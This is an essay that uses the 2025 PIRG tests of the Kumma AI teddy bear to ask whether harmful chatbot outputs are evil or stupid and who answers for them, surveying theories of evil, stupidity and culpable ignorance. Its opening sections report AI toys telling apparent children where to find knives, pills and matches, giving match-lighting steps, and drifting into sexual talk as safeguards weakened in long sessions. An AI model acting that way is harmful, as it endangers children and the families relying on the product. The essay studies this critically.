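# Whether harmful AI outputs are evil or stupid, and who is responsible for them

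## What happens when a machine gives a child dangerous advice?

FoloToy, a toy company in Singapore, sells a $99 talking teddy bear called Kumma. A speaker inside the bear connects over the internet to a chatbot, which in 2025 was OpenAI's GPT-4o by default. In November of that year, a consumer group reported that the bear would tell anyone who asked where to look for knives, pills and matches in a house.

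Such an answer is a harmful output, meaning an answer or action by an AI system that causes harm or makes it more likely, whatever the reason behind it. Even people who agree that a toy should never talk this way disagree about what kind of failure it is. Some call it evil, which usually implies a choice by someone who can be held responsible. Others call it stupid, and still others think both words apply only to people. People also disagree about whether responsibility for the harm lies with the toymaker, OpenAI, the parents who bought the bear, or conceivably the machine itself.

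### The tests of Kumma

The consumer group was the US PIRG Education Fund, which has published a report on unsafe toys every year for four decades. In *Trouble in Toyland 2025*, Murray, Cross and colleagues (2025) describe buying four AI toys to test. One could not hold an internet connection, which left Kumma, a stuffed rocket called Grok from the company Curio (unrelated to the chatbot of the same name), and a small wheeled robot called Miko 3. The testers asked about guns, knives, matches, pills and plastic bags, and about sex, drugs and violence. They asked at the start of a conversation and again in longer sessions of ten minutes to an hour.

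When a tester asked where to find knives in the house, Kumma began with a remark about keeping everyone safe, then suggested looking "in a kitchen drawer or in a knife block on the countertop". Only after giving these locations did it advise asking an adult, who could show the child where the knives were. The bear also gave locations for pills, matches and plastic bags. Its competitors did better. Curio's rocket refused to answer most of these questions but said plastic bags were in a kitchen drawer, and Miko 3, with its user age set to five, gave locations for plastic bags and matches.

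Kumma also gave four numbered steps for lighting a match, along with a warning never to play with matches alone and an offer to talk about fireflies instead. This answer came from Mistral Large, a model made by the French company Mistral, not from OpenAI's model. The testers had switched the bear to Mistral Large on a website where FoloToy lets owners choose among several models. Press coverage often did not distinguish between the two models' answers.

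Kumma gave worse answers in longer conversations. Early on, it tended to give a little information about a mature topic and then change the subject. In longer sessions on GPT-4o, it discussed sexual practices in detail and brought up themes that the testers had not mentioned. OpenAI had already acknowledged the general problem in an August 2025 statement, which Murray and colleagues quote, saying that its safeguards can be "less reliable in long interactions". The report documents this decline in Kumma only for sexual topics and does not link the answer about knives to a long conversation.

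The testers acknowledged that they were adults and that no child took part, though they consulted developmental psychologists about the method. They thought it unlikely that a child would use the sexual term that set off one of the worst exchanges, or would phrase the follow-up questions as they had. They also warned that the toys gave different answers to the same question at different times, so the printed answers are only a sample. Swissinfo's *Brinquedos com IA provocam polêmica e fabricantes prometem reforçar segurança* reports that FoloToy's chief executive, Wang Le, later complained that PIRG had used words no child would say, but added that the company had used the episode to widen the vocabulary in its filters.

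That objection has some force for the sexual material but very little for the knives, because a four-year-old could ask "Where can I find knives in the house?" without help.

### Suspension and return

PIRG released its findings on November 13, 2025. OpenAI suspended FoloToy's access to its models a day later, according to *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids*. OpenAI said it had suspended "this developer" for violating its policies, according to OPB's *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn against AI* (2025). eNCA's *Singapore AI teddy back on sale after recall over sex chat scare* quotes FoloToy's statement to PIRG that it had stopped selling all its products and begun a safety audit of the whole range.

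On November 25, FoloToy announced that it was gradually restoring sales after "a full week of rigorous review", according to Must Share News' *S’pore firm’s AI teddy back on shelves after suspension*.

Reports differ on which model the bear came back with. Gizmodo found FoloToy's website still advertising GPT-4o, while Must Share News found the same site naming Coze, a chatbot service from the Chinese company ByteDance. KnowTechie reported that owners could pick two versions of OpenAI's newer GPT-5.1 on FoloToy's web portal, and inferred that OpenAI had quietly let the company back in. Landymore, in *OpenAI Restores GPT Access for Teddy Bear That Recommended Pills and Knives*, wrote only that OpenAI had "seemingly" restored access. In January 2026 Wang told the news agency AFP that the bear had moved from GPT-4o to GPT-5. By then it had a recommended minimum age of three, whereas the version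 PIRG bought had come with no age range.

In December 2025 PIRG reported that Kumma no longer explained how to light matches or discussed the sexual topics of the first test. A year later PIRG tested seven toys, and ConsumerAffairs' *These popular Christmas toys could put your kids at risk* lists Kumma among those that had improved. But the improvement may not extend to knives. In CBS News' *Maryland group shares annual "Trouble in Toyland" list ahead of holiday shopping*, a PIRG associate states that all seven toys gave some information about where to find dangerous household objects. That would include Kumma if it was one of the seven, as the ConsumerAffairs summary implies.

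Other toys had meanwhile become the worst cases. Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026) describes a $120 stuffed panda from GoLabs that listed ten places to find knives. In December 2026 Amazon was removing most children's chatbot toys from its American site. International Business Times UK's *Amazon Pulls AI Toys After 'Chucky-Like' Accidents Expose Disturbing Dangers* names eight affected brands, and FoloToy is not among them.

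### An older case, and how chatbots differ

Machines gave children dangerous advice before chatbots of this kind existed. In December 2021 a ten-year-old girl asked Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant, for a challenge. International Business Times' *Amazon's Alexa 'Challenges' 10-Year-Old Girl To Touch Penny To Live Electrical Socket* quotes the reply, which began "Here's something I found on the web", named the website, and described plugging a phone charger halfway into a wall outlet and touching a penny to the exposed prongs. The stunt had circulated on TikTok since early 2020, and experts had warned that it could cause fires and electrocution. According to NY1 (2021), the girl's mother was in the room, the girl never tried it, and Amazon fixed the fault soon after learning of it.

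Alexa's answer can be traced to a person who wrote the words on a web page and a search system that picked the page without any check that caught the danger. Replies from older talking toys were even simpler to trace. Mattel's Hello Barbie, from 2015, chose its replies from thousands of lines that human writers had scripted.

Kumma's answer about knives was generated by GPT-4o, not written by a person. GPT-4o is a large language model, a program that takes in text and computes how likely each possible next fragment is. Its behaviour depends on a vast set of adjustable numbers, which the developer first sets by having the program repeatedly predict the next fragment in an enormous body of text from books and the internet. Writing about kitchens mentions drawers and knife blocks, so a model that predicts such writing well will also produce sentences about them.

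A model trained only in this way continues text, which doesn't always produce a useful or safe answer. So the developer trains it further. People, or other models following written guidelines, compare candidate replies, and the training adjusts the model's numbers to make the preferred kind more likely. Raters tend to prefer replies that are helpful and replies that are careful. Kumma's mixture of a true location and a safety warning looks like a compromise between helpfulness and caution, though that is a guess from the reply's form.

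The company that builds the product then usually places its own instructions ahead of every conversation, where the user does not see them. For example, it might instruct the model to speak as a friendly bear and specify that the listener is a small child. It can also add filters that block certain words or topics. Murray and colleagues found that FoloToy, unlike some competitors, did not claim on its website to have robust guardrails.

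Each time the user speaks, the model receives the new question together with as much of the earlier conversation as the product keeps. After an hour of talk, the builder's instructions are a small part of a long text, which is one plausible reason why safeguards weaken. In KERO's *AI toys marketed to kids can veer into explicit conversations*, PIRG's R.J. Cross reports that two toys in the 2026 tests began by treating the user as a child but lost that context, one after about 20 minutes and the other after 30 to 40. The GoLabs panda had a long-term memory, and turning it off and on again did not restore its safeguards. Miko 3, in the 2025 tests, kept almost nothing from one prompt to the next, which made it duller to talk to but left less room for a conversation to drift.

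The last step is sampling. The model computes a probability for every possible next fragment, and the program usually draws one at random in proportion to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. A setting called temperature controls how often less likely fragments come up. Suppose a bear has a 95% chance of refusing the knife question and a 5% chance of answering it. A tester who asks once will probably see a refusal, but one who asks twenty times will more likely than not see at least one answer. A single transcript therefore shows what a toy can produce, but not how often it does so. PIRG's 2025 report gives no rates for Kumma. In its own assessment of AI toys, Common Sense Media (2026), a nonprofit that reviews media for families, judged 27% of the outputs inappropriate for children.

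The developer trains the model, the deployer puts it into a product, and the user prompts it. For the knife answer, these were OpenAI, FoloToy and a PIRG tester. (OpenAI called FoloToy "this developer" in its statement, but here FoloToy is the deployer.) For the match-lighting answer, the developer was Mistral, because the person setting up the bear had changed one option on a website. Cross said in WTKR's *New report warns parents about popular holiday toys* that the chatbots are usually the ones adults use, and that "it's up to some third party" to make them fit for children.

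### Four meanings of "responsible"

Suppose a five-year-old asks Kumma about knives, then takes one from the drawer and cuts their hand. "Responsible" has at least four meanings here, so people who seem to disagree about who is responsible may just mean different things by the word.

Causal responsibility is the least demanding kind. Anything that helped cause the injury has some of it, including the bear's answer and the unlocked drawer. People don't resent an icy road for causing a crash, even though it is responsible in this sense.

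Role responsibility consists of the duties that come with a position, and it exists before anything goes wrong. For example, parents have a duty to supervise their children, and toymakers have a duty to test their toys. Companies can also assign such duties to each other. When PIRG asked OpenAI about toys that use its models, the company pointed to usage policies that require deployers to "keep minors safe". OpenAI itself does not permit children under 13 to use its models, and the testers asked why it let other companies sell those models to that group. When a reporter for Denver7's *Are AI toys safe for kids?* asked Danny Katz of PIRG's Colorado branch about responsibility, he named manufacturers, retailers and regulators, and described what each of them ought to be doing. His answer concerns the duties of each role, not who is to blame for a particular injury such as a cut hand.

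To be morally responsible for something is to be an appropriate target of blame or praise for it. On most accounts, this requires some understanding of what one is doing and some control over it. A toddler who hands a knife to a baby may therefore cause an injury without deserving blame for it. Whether a machine could ever be morally responsible is much disputed.

Legal responsibility depends on whether a court or regulator may order someone to pay, ban a product, or punish someone. It often follows moral responsibility, but many legal systems make the seller of a defective product pay for injuries without proof of carelessness, and a person can deserve blame for cruelty that no law forbids.

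### What to call the output, and who answers for it

The dispute over the bear raises two questions, what to call its output and who is responsible for it, and answering one does not settle the other. If the bear is merely stupid, someone may still be at fault for its answer. And even if somebody must be at fault and the people involved all meant well, it does not follow that the machine is malevolent.

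Three toy bears could give the knife answer in exactly the same words for different reasons. The first follows instructions from an employee with a grudge who wanted to steer children towards blades. The second comes from a careless toymaker that never told the model its users were children. The third comes from a careful company that wrote clear instructions and tested for months, but the model happened to sample an improbable answer. One could call the model's part stupid in all three cases, but that would not excuse the employee or make the careful company as blameworthy as the careless one. The blame differs because of what people knew, wanted and neglected, which can't be determined from the bear's reply.

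Deciding who is responsible for the harm doesn't settle how to describe the output. A court might order the careless toymaker to pay for the child's stitches without deciding whether the model had any grasp of what a knife does to a hand, or whether it had anything that could be called an aim. Describing the output is hard partly because the answer about the knives was true. Most kitchens do keep their knives in a drawer or a block. The same sentence would be a good answer for an adult cooking in a rented flat, so if the bear failed to understand something, it was that it was talking to a child.

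## What separates evil from stupidity?

Failing to notice that the listener is a child sounds like stupidity. Whether it could also be evil depends on what the two words mean, and philosophers disagree about both. Socrates thought people do wrong only by mistake. Dietrich Bonhoeffer, a German pastor who resisted the Nazis, thought stupidity was more dangerous than malice. Hannah Arendt, who reported on the trial of an organiser of the Holocaust, thought she saw something in him that was neither malice nor stupidity.

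### Broad and narrow evil

In its broad sense, "evil" covers anything bad, including a toothache or a harmless lie. Theologians usually mean this when they ask why a good and all-powerful God would allow evil, and they divide it into moral evil, which responsible agents bring about, and natural evil, which no such agent causes. In the narrow sense, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Concept of Evil* (2013), the word describes only the most despicable actions and people. This sense applies only to moral agents, beings whose actions can be right or wrong, so a hurricane or a rattlesnake cannot do evil even if it kills someone.

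A child's cut hand is an evil in the broad sense, whatever caused it. People who argue over whether Kumma's answer was evil mean evil in the narrow sense, as do most philosophers who have written about evil since the 1980s.

Philosophers generally agree that to do evil, someone must act voluntarily, intend or at least foresee the victim's suffering, and have no moral justification. Most add that the harm must be serious. They disagree about motive, and about whether evil differs from ordinary wrongdoing in kind or only in degree.

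### What makes an act evil

Immanuel Kant located evil in the will. In *Religion Within the Limits of Reason Alone* (1793) he described three grades of evil. A frail person tries to do the right thing because it is right, but gives in to temptation. An impure person does the right thing, but partly for some other reason, such as profit. A wicked person puts self-love ahead of morality and does right only when it pays. Kant ranked impurity as worse than frailty, even though the impure person does what is right and the frail one doesn't, because he judged people's reasons for acting rather than the results.

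Kant's standard is a poor test for the gravest wrongs. By that standard, a shopkeeper who tells the truth only to protect his reputation and a man who tortures for pleasure both have a wicked will. Most philosophers now writing about evil think a theory of evil should distinguish between the two.

The American philosopher Claudia Card defined evils as "reasonably foreseeable intolerable harms produced by inexcusable wrongs". A harm is intolerable if it makes life not worth living from the point of view of the person living it. Severe pain, a lack of clean water or a lack of all human company can do this. Card left motive out on purpose because she cared more about relieving victims' suffering than about understanding perpetrators. According to the encyclopedia's entry, she requires evildoers to actually foresee the harm. Her wording seems looser, since a harm can be reasonably foreseeable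 even if the person who causes it never bothered to foresee it.

Todd Calder argues that an evildoer must want the victim to suffer significant harm, or want something that cannot happen without that harm, and must want it for the sake of an unworthy goal. A goal is unworthy if the world would be no better with the goal achieved and the victim harmed than with neither. Calder concludes that evil differs in kind from ordinary wrongdoing, because people can lie, cheat and take reckless risks without wanting anybody hurt.

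Luke Russell thinks the difference is one of degree. He defines an action as evil if it is wrong, it does extreme harm to at least one victim, and the wrongdoer is fully culpable for that harm (quoted in Crofts 2022, *Being Evil*, a review of Russell's book of the same name). He also counts actions suitably connected to an extreme harm that was possible but did not occur, such as an attempted bombing in which the bomb fails to go off. He does not require the wrongdoer to have any special motive.

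Others define evil by a single feature of the evildoer's mind. For Hillel Steiner, that feature is taking pleasure in doing wrong. For Eve Garrard, it is something the evildoer lacks. Most people who come across a child drowning in a shallow pond do not weigh the rescue against keeping their clothes clean, because the child's need stops them from considering their clothes at all. Garrard's evildoer gives weight to his clothes and none to the child's need.

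These definitions lead to different verdicts on a factory owner who pours poison into a river to save money, knowing that a village downstream drinks from it. If villagers die, Card and Russell would both call this evil. Calder probably would too, since the owner wants the poison in the river and it can't be there without making people ill. Steiner would not, unless the owner enjoys it. Garrard's verdict depends on whether the owner gave the villagers' lives any weight, and her critics object that a faint twinge of conscience shouldn't clear him of evil. If the owner never asked whether anyone drank the water, Calder would have to call this ordinary wrongdoing, because the owner had no desire to make anyone ill. It is unclear whether Russell would call it evil, since he requires full culpability, but Card's definition might still cover it.

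Crofts finds a gap in how Russell's definition of evil applies to companies. Under that definition, a company that does a little harm to a great many people, for example by polluting the air, does no evil if no single victim suffers extremely.

Calling the bear itself evil, rather than its answer, would be a claim about its character. For Russell, an evil person is someone strongly disposed to do evil when nobody is deceiving, threatening or pressuring them. He adds the condition about pressure because of Stanley Milgram's experiments, in which a researcher told volunteers to give another person what they believed were dangerous electric shocks, and most of them did. Without the condition, most people might count as evil. Calder is less sure that this would be a mistake, since ordinary people may really become evil in a bad enough setting. By Russell's reasoning, an answer that a tester coaxes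 out of a chatbot over an hour is weaker evidence of its dispositions than an answer to a plain question, such as the one about the knife.

### The case for dropping the word

Some philosophers would rather do without "evil", a position Garrard and McNaughton call eliminativism. They contrast it with assimilationism, which holds that evil acts are just extremely wrong or harmful ones, and with their own view, distinctivism, which holds that evil differs in kind from even extreme wrongness.

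People call massacres evil without believing in devils, and neither Card's definition of evil nor Russell's mentions anything supernatural. This makes it fairly easy to answer the complaint that the word implies devils and dark forces.

A more serious complaint is that the word "evil" explains nothing. Phillip Cole, a leading sceptic, discusses the two ten-year-old boys who tortured and murdered a two-year-old, James Bulger, in England in 1993. Other boys with similar upbringings do little harm, so people call these two evil to explain the difference. Cole thinks the word only stands in for a missing explanation. Garrard replies that calling the act evil partly explains it, because doing so attributes the act to a particular kind of motive. Defenders also point out that "wrong" explains no more than "evil" does, and the sceptics do not propose to drop the word "wrong".

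Sceptics also argue that the word "evil" does harm. When George W. Bush called Iran, Iraq and North Korea an "axis of evil" in 2002, he probably made peaceful relations with them less likely. Friedrich Nietzsche argued in the nineteenth century that the weak invented the concept out of resentment, to take revenge on their oppressors. Card answers that people abuse every moral word, including "right" and "wrong", and that victims who call their treatment evil are often right that someone has wronged them. The best reason for keeping the word may be Daniel Haybron's point that no number of "very"s before "wrong" is enough to describe Hitler or the Holocaust.

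Cole's complaint about explanation is stronger than the others when applied to chatbots. Calling a model evil doesn't help an engineer understand why it named the kitchen drawer. It also suggests that the model wants to do harm, which would need separate evidence.

### Stupidity as a mistake, and as a lack of judgement

Theories of stupidity vary at least as widely. Spiegel (2027), in *Stupidity and Self-Absorption*, sorts existing theories by whether they treat stupidity as an inability, an intellectual vice or a moral failing. He then adds his own theory, that stupid people resist reality because they are too absorbed in themselves.

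The oldest and most radical of these views is that nobody does wrong knowingly, which Socrates argues in Plato's dialogues. In the *Meno*, he starts from the claim that everybody wants what is good for them. Someone who pursues a bad thing must therefore mistake it for a good one, because nobody would want it knowing that it would make him miserable. Socrates also held that injustice harms the person who commits it, so a thief has misjudged his own interests. In the *Protagoras*, he compares the error to misjudging size by eye. Nearby pleasures look bigger than they are, as nearby objects do, and people need skill in measuring to correct for this.

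If Socrates was right that no one knowingly does wrong, every wrongdoer needs a teacher more than a judge. In Plato's account of his trial, Socrates argues that if he corrupted the young without meaning to, his accusers should have taken him aside and instructed him. Aristotle objected that people plainly do act against what they know to be best, as many do when they try to give up drinking. Kant called this failing frailty.

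A sadist raises a different difficulty for Socrates. He may well be wrong about what makes a life go well, but he knows his victim is in pain, because causing that pain is his aim. Any ignorance he has would be about why the pain should stop him.

Kant used "stupidity" much more narrowly, to mean a lack of judgement, by which he meant the ability to tell whether a rule applies to a particular case. A doctor may have memorised the textbooks and still fail to recognise a disease in a patient. Golob, in *A New Theory of Stupidity*, explains why Kant thought this incurable. A teacher can give the doctor another rule about when to apply the old ones, but applying that rule also takes judgement. Kant distinguished such people from "simpletons", who can't take in much to begin with.

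Kant's description fits the knife answer fairly well. A model such as GPT-4o can write at length about keeping knives away from children, and Kumma's reply opened with a remark about safety. The error was in applying the general rule to this particular listener.

Golob's own theory reverses Kant's. He thinks stupid people undermine their own goals because they lack the right concept for a task or can barely access it. His example is Douglas Haig, who commanded British forces on the Western Front from December 1915. Another general supposedly remarked that Haig thought of trench warfare as "mobile operations at the halt", as if it were a cavalry campaign that had stopped moving. Golob doesn't vouch for the history, but if the remark was accurate, Haig was stupid in Golob's sense, and a cleverer officer with the same training would have done little better. If Haig had understood trench warfare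 but been too lazy to think about it, Golob would call that negligence instead.

Golob doubts that blame is much use against stupidity, because people inherit most of their concepts from the traditions that train them. He compares his approach to public health, which looks for the source of an infection rather than scolding patients.

Because he defines stupidity relative to a goal, the same behaviour can be stupid or shrewd. Village elders who blame illness on witches are stupid if they want to cure it, but may be shrewd if they want to deflect questions about their own leadership. So whether Kumma's answer was stupid in this sense depends on what, if anything, the model was aiming at. If it aimed only to produce the sort of reply its training had rewarded, it might have succeeded completely.

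### Stupidity and thoughtlessness under the Nazis

Bonhoeffer wrote about stupidity a few months before the Gestapo arrested him in April 1943. According to The Raven's *The Great Masquerade of Evil*, the passage comes from his essay "After Ten Years", which he gave to friends as a Christmas present and hid in the rafters of his house. He had already joined a plot to kill Hitler, and the Nazis executed him for it in 1945.

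In the passage now known as *On Stupidity*, Bonhoeffer claims that "stupidity is a more dangerous enemy of the good than malice". People can expose evil and stop it by force, and it tends to leave even those who take part uneasy. A stupid person is pleased with himself and dismisses facts he cannot refute. Bonhoeffer denied that this had much to do with intellect, since he had met quick-witted people who were stupid and slow-witted people who weren't. He thought people become stupid, or let it happen to them, when a rising political or religious power takes away their independence, and that they then start to talk in slogans. Such a person becomes a "mindless tool", capable of any evil and unable to see that it is evil, and instruction won't help until someone or something has set him free.

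Bonhoeffer called the link between power and stupidity almost a law, but his only evidence was his own observation of one dictatorship. The idea is also easy to misuse, because anyone can dismiss stubborn opponents as being under a spell. Bonhoeffer used the phrase "mindless tool" for people who had given up their independence, so it may not fit a chatbot.

Arendt, a German-born political thinker, covered the trial of Adolf Eichmann in Jerusalem in 1961 for *The New Yorker*. Eichmann had organised the transport of Jews to the Nazi camps. Ten years earlier Arendt had described the camps as "radical evil", beyond any humanly understandable motive. But she considered Eichmann terrifyingly normal and thought his great failing was "sheer thoughtlessness", which she called "by no means identical with stupidity". She summed this up as "the banality of evil". The phrase became far more famous than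 her explanation of it, although according to Public Seminar's *Arendt, Eichmann and Thoughtlessness* (2015) it appears only once in the main text of her book and once in the postscript.

In a later essay, which the legal philosopher David Luban quotes, Arendt again denied that Eichmann was stupid and wrote of "a curious, quite authentic inability to think". Luban admits that the distinction between stupidity and this inability isn't obvious. One way to draw it is that a stupid person can't work out the answer to a question, whereas a thoughtless one never raises it. Eichmann could solve hard scheduling problems, but he didn't ask himself what the trains were for, or at least not in a way that troubled him. The word "inability" is awkward for Arendt, because people don't usually blame someone for failing to do what he can't, and she had no doubt that Eichmann deserved to hang.

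Other writers have disputed Arendt's diagnosis. Vetlesen denies that Eichmann's failure was one of judgement and puts more weight on his lack of feeling for his victims. According to Crofts, Russell regards the portrait of a thoughtless man without malice as thoroughly debunked. Eichmann spoke as a convinced and unrepentant Nazi in interviews that a Dutch journalist recorded in Argentina in the 1950s. Russell still accepts Arendt's general point that ordinary people with ordinary motives can do extreme wrongs. Officials of the kind she described may well exist even if Eichmann was not one of them.

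### When ignorance is itself a fault

Bonhoeffer's fool and Arendt's official both fail to see something, and failing to see is often an excuse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* gives the example of John, who presses a button that starts a treadmill while Mary is standing on it, and she falls. As a first approximation, people may blame John only if he was aware that pressing the button would do this and that it mattered morally. This awareness doesn't have to be strict knowledge, because, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility* notes, someone who does what he believes is wrong can hardly excuse himself by saying he didn't know it for certain.

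Since Aristotle, philosophers have held that ignorance excuses people only if they aren't to blame for it. A man who fires into some bushes and hits somebody has an excuse if he had no reason to think anyone was there, but not if he heard voices and chose not to look. Blameworthy ignorance often comes from self-deception. People who half suspect an unpleasant truth avoid thinking about it, distract themselves with rationalisations, ignore the evidence they have, and don't look for more.

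It is harder to say what makes ignorance blameworthy when nobody chose it. Suppose an uncle minding a toddler leaves a carving knife on a low table, and it never occurs to him that she could reach it. *Ethics of ignorance* (Wieland, 2020) describes two rival views. Volitionists hold that the uncle is culpable only if he was aware that he ought to find out more, for instance because he thought of checking the room and decided not to. Attributionists hold that he is culpable if his ignorance comes from a lack of moral concern, whether or not he was aware that he should check.

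Each view lets off some people who seem to be at fault. Volitionists have to excuse a great deal of carelessness, because often no one knowingly decided not to look. In *A capacitarian account of culpable ignorance*, Rudy objects that they rely on too narrow an idea of control. Attributionists seem to have no grounds for blaming an uncle who adores the child and was merely thinking about something else. On Rudy's capacity-based account, roughly, the uncle had control because he was able to notice the knife and had a fair chance to do so. This matches the ordinary idea of negligence better than the rival views do. But people can't decide to notice what they haven't noticed, so a volitionist will still ask in what sense the uncle could have done better at that moment.

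Ignorance of a fact also differs from ignorance of a moral truth. A cook who serves peanuts without knowing about a guest's allergy has an excuse, at least if he had no reason to ask. A cook who knows about the allergy and sees nothing wrong with serving them is much harder to excuse, and some philosophers hold that moral ignorance of this kind rarely excuses anyone. Susan Wolf disagrees about at least some cases. She imagines Jojo, the son of a brutal dictator, who grows up at his father's side believing there is nothing wrong with torturing people. Wolf thinks Jojo is not responsible for the torture he later orders, because his upbringing has left him unable to see that it is wrong.

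### Psychopaths

Psychopaths raise the same question most clearly. They may have normal intelligence, but they typically lack empathy, guilt and remorse, and they seem not to care whether an action is right or wrong.

Part of the dispute is whether psychopaths know that their crimes are wrong. Under the M'Naghten rules, the traditional English test for insanity, a defendant has a defence if a disease of the mind kept him from knowing what he was doing or that it was wrong. Philosophers called motivational internalists think that nobody can truly believe an act is wrong and feel no reluctance to do it. If they are right, a psychopath who says "I know murder is wrong" knows only that society has a rule against it. Externalists think moral knowledge requires only intellect, which psychopaths have.

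Levy (2014), in *Psychopaths and blame*, tries to avoid this argument. He argues that even if psychopaths understand what morality requires, their actions lack the content that full blame would need, because someone who doesn't properly appreciate what it is to suffer cannot intend suffering the way other people can. The opposing side holds that contempt for others is enough for blame. Talbert (2021), in *Psychopaths and Symmetry*, replies to the philosopher Dana Nelkin, who thinks that psychopaths are not open to blame. He argues that a person who deliberately hurts others because he judges that their pain doesn't count has shown them the kind of disregard that people resent, whether or not he could have judged differently.

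Everyday reactions are also mixed. People go easier on a small child who fails to grasp that hitting hurts, but they are usually more horrified when an adult killer feels nothing for his victims, although he too lacks something he would need to behave well. In *Sinful AI*, Wilby (2023) suggests that whether a lack of sympathy excuses someone depends on the act. It may excuse a psychopath's small unkindness, but seeing that torture is wrong takes so little sympathy that people can fairly expect it of him.

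The Brains Blog's *Are Psychopaths Responsible?* distinguishes attributability, or whether an action expresses someone's character, from accountability, or whether others can fairly hold that person to a moral demand. The psychopath's cruelty is clearly attributable to him, and his blindness to moral reasons makes it look worse, but that blindness also makes it less fair to demand that he act on those reasons. Levy and Nelkin would question whether an action can even be cruel if the person doing it has no real grasp of what cruelty does. The crux is whether not caring about other people is an attitude, for which someone can deserve blame, or only the absence of one, which is closer to blindness or deafness.

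### Four tests, and the bear

Most of these theories use some combination of four criteria: whether someone understood the harm, what attitude they took to it, how much control they had, and how serious the harm was.

| Case | Understanding of the harm | Attitude to it | Control | Gravity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A sadist who tortures a prisoner | Knows that the victim suffers | Wants the suffering | Full | Extreme |
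| An official of Arendt's kind who schedules deportation trains | Knows the facts but never dwells on what they mean for the passengers | Indifferent; cares about the job | Full, though under orders | Extreme |
| A negligent adult who leaves a knife near a toddler | Knows that knives cut but doesn't think of it at the time | Would be horrified | Could have noticed and moved the knife | Anything from a scratch to a death |
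| A small child who hands a knife to a baby | Little or none | Friendly or curious | Little | Anything from a scratch to a death |

On every theory except the sceptics', the sadist does evil. Card and Russell also count the official as evil, but Steiner would do so only if the official enjoyed his work. Almost nobody would call the negligent adult evil, though the adult is at fault, and the child isn't even at fault. The adult and the child may cause the same injury, so the severity of the harm can't be what separates them.

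The gravity of the harm is the easiest test to apply to the bear's answer. It depends on the child, the knife, and who else is in the kitchen, not on how the model works. If children asked the bear about knives, most of its answers would probably cause no harm and a few would lead to cuts. Only a death or a lasting injury would come close to the harm Card and Russell have in mind.

Understanding depends partly on the machine and partly on FoloToy. The answer linked knives with safety and advised asking an adult, so the model could at least produce the right words about the danger. Philosophers disagree about whether that amounts to understanding. But the model also needed information from FoloToy about who was listening. If FoloToy's instructions said that the user was a small child, the model had the rule and the relevant fact and failed to put them together, which is Kant's stupidity. If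 the instructions didn't mention children, the model was more like the cook who had never heard about the allergy, and FoloToy should have supplied the missing fact.

Attitude depends entirely on facts about the machine. Nothing in the answer suggests the sadist's wish to do harm, and the advice to find an adult counts against it. Indifference is harder to rule out. Yacobi (2025), a physicist, writes in the short essay *Moral Limits in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* that AI systems do not hate or intend harm, "but they also do not care". An icy road does not care either, so the bear's indifference would resemble the official's only if the model could have cared about the child.

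Control is a fact about the machine too, but it is easier to investigate. A chatbot shows signs of control if it changes its answer for a good reason, but not if its answers merely vary at random, as dice rolls do. A tester could ask Kumma the knife question several hundred times, mention in half of the conversations that the speaker is three years old, and compare how often the bear names the drawer in each half.

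## Is harm done by machines a third kind of evil?

Theologians divide evil in the broad sense into moral and natural evil. Some philosophers think harm from machines, such as a cut hand after a chat with Kumma, fits neither category, and have proposed a third, artificial evil.

### Between cruelty and earthquakes

A coachman who beats his horse does moral evil, while cancer and earthquakes are natural evils. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kinds and Origins of Evil* says that, outside religion, many people would hesitate to call a hurricane evil.

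The border between moral and natural evil has never been fixed. In the Book of Job, Eliphaz argues that Job's misfortunes must be a punishment for something he did, which would make them moral evils. Droughts and floods look less natural once people learn that their own emissions helped to cause them. Floridi and Sanders (2001), in *Artificial evil and the foundation of computer ethics*, point out that technology also turns some natural evils into moral ones. Smallpox was a natural evil when nobody could prevent it, but a death from it today would be a moral one.

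By that reasoning, harm done by a chatbot should clearly count as moral evil, since people build chatbots from start to finish. But the knife answer doesn't resemble the usual cases of moral evil, because nobody at OpenAI or FoloToy wrote the sentence or, as far as anyone has shown, wanted a child to hear it. It isn't much like an earthquake either, because FoloToy chose to put a chatbot in a toy bear.

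The encyclopedia also discusses systemic evil, such as entrenched racism or a totalitarian state, which, like harm done by machines, doesn't fit either of the two usual kinds of evil. In her early work, Arendt held that the evil of a totalitarian system is greater than the sum of what its members contribute, so no individual or group is fully responsible for it.

### How Floridi and Sanders define artificial evil

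The philosopher Luciano Floridi and the computer scientist J.W. Sanders, then both at Oxford, argued for a third category of evil. They start from harms such as a death because traffic delayed an ambulance, or the extra risk to a patient whose monitor restarts during surgery because two programs are incompatible. They think people who call these harms "bad luck" or a "technical incident" are only admitting ignorance.

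In their model of action, an agent starts a process, a patient receives it, and the action is the series of messages that changes the patient's state. They borrow the idea from object-oriented programming, a way of writing software in which each object holds data together with procedures for reacting to messages. The effect of a message depends on the procedures of the object that receives it, so no message is evil in itself.

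This suits the bear rather well, since the knife answer is harmless to an adult cook but not to a four-year-old.

Floridi and Sanders define an evil action as one or more messages from an agent that damage, or could damage, the patient's welfare "severely and unnecessarily". The definition leaves out the agent's state of mind, which was what mattered to Kant. An agent is evil only in a secondary sense, if it regularly produces evil actions. Every evil action has a source and at least a possible victim, although in a large system nobody may be able to identify the source.

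An agent here is any system that changes its surroundings. It is artificial if it would not exist without people. It is autonomous if it has some control over its states and actions, senses its environment and responds to changes there, and pursues its own goals over time without direct intervention from other agents. These two distinctions sort agents into four kinds. The examples here come from the paper.

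| | Autonomous | Not autonomous |
|---|---|---|
| Natural | A person, an animal | A flood, an earthquake |
| Artificial | A robot, a software virus, an expert system | Traffic, inflation, pollution |

Moral evil is then any evil produced by a responsible person or another responsible natural, autonomous agent. Natural evil comes from events such as floods, and from people and animals who aren't directly responsible, such as a healthy carrier who unknowingly spreads a disease. Artificial evil comes from anything in the bottom row. Kumma would probably count as autonomous, although it is hard to say what a toy's "own goals" would be. The test can't be very demanding, since the list includes expert systems, which apply rules supplied by specialists.

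Floridi and Sanders raise the objection that artificial evil may just be moral evil under another name, since whoever builds a machine answers for what it does. They concede this for artificial agents that are not autonomous. Pollution, for example, follows directly from what people do, so people are directly accountable for it. But they list traffic as another such agent. By their own reasoning, then, the delayed ambulance they used to show the need for a new category is an ordinary moral evil.

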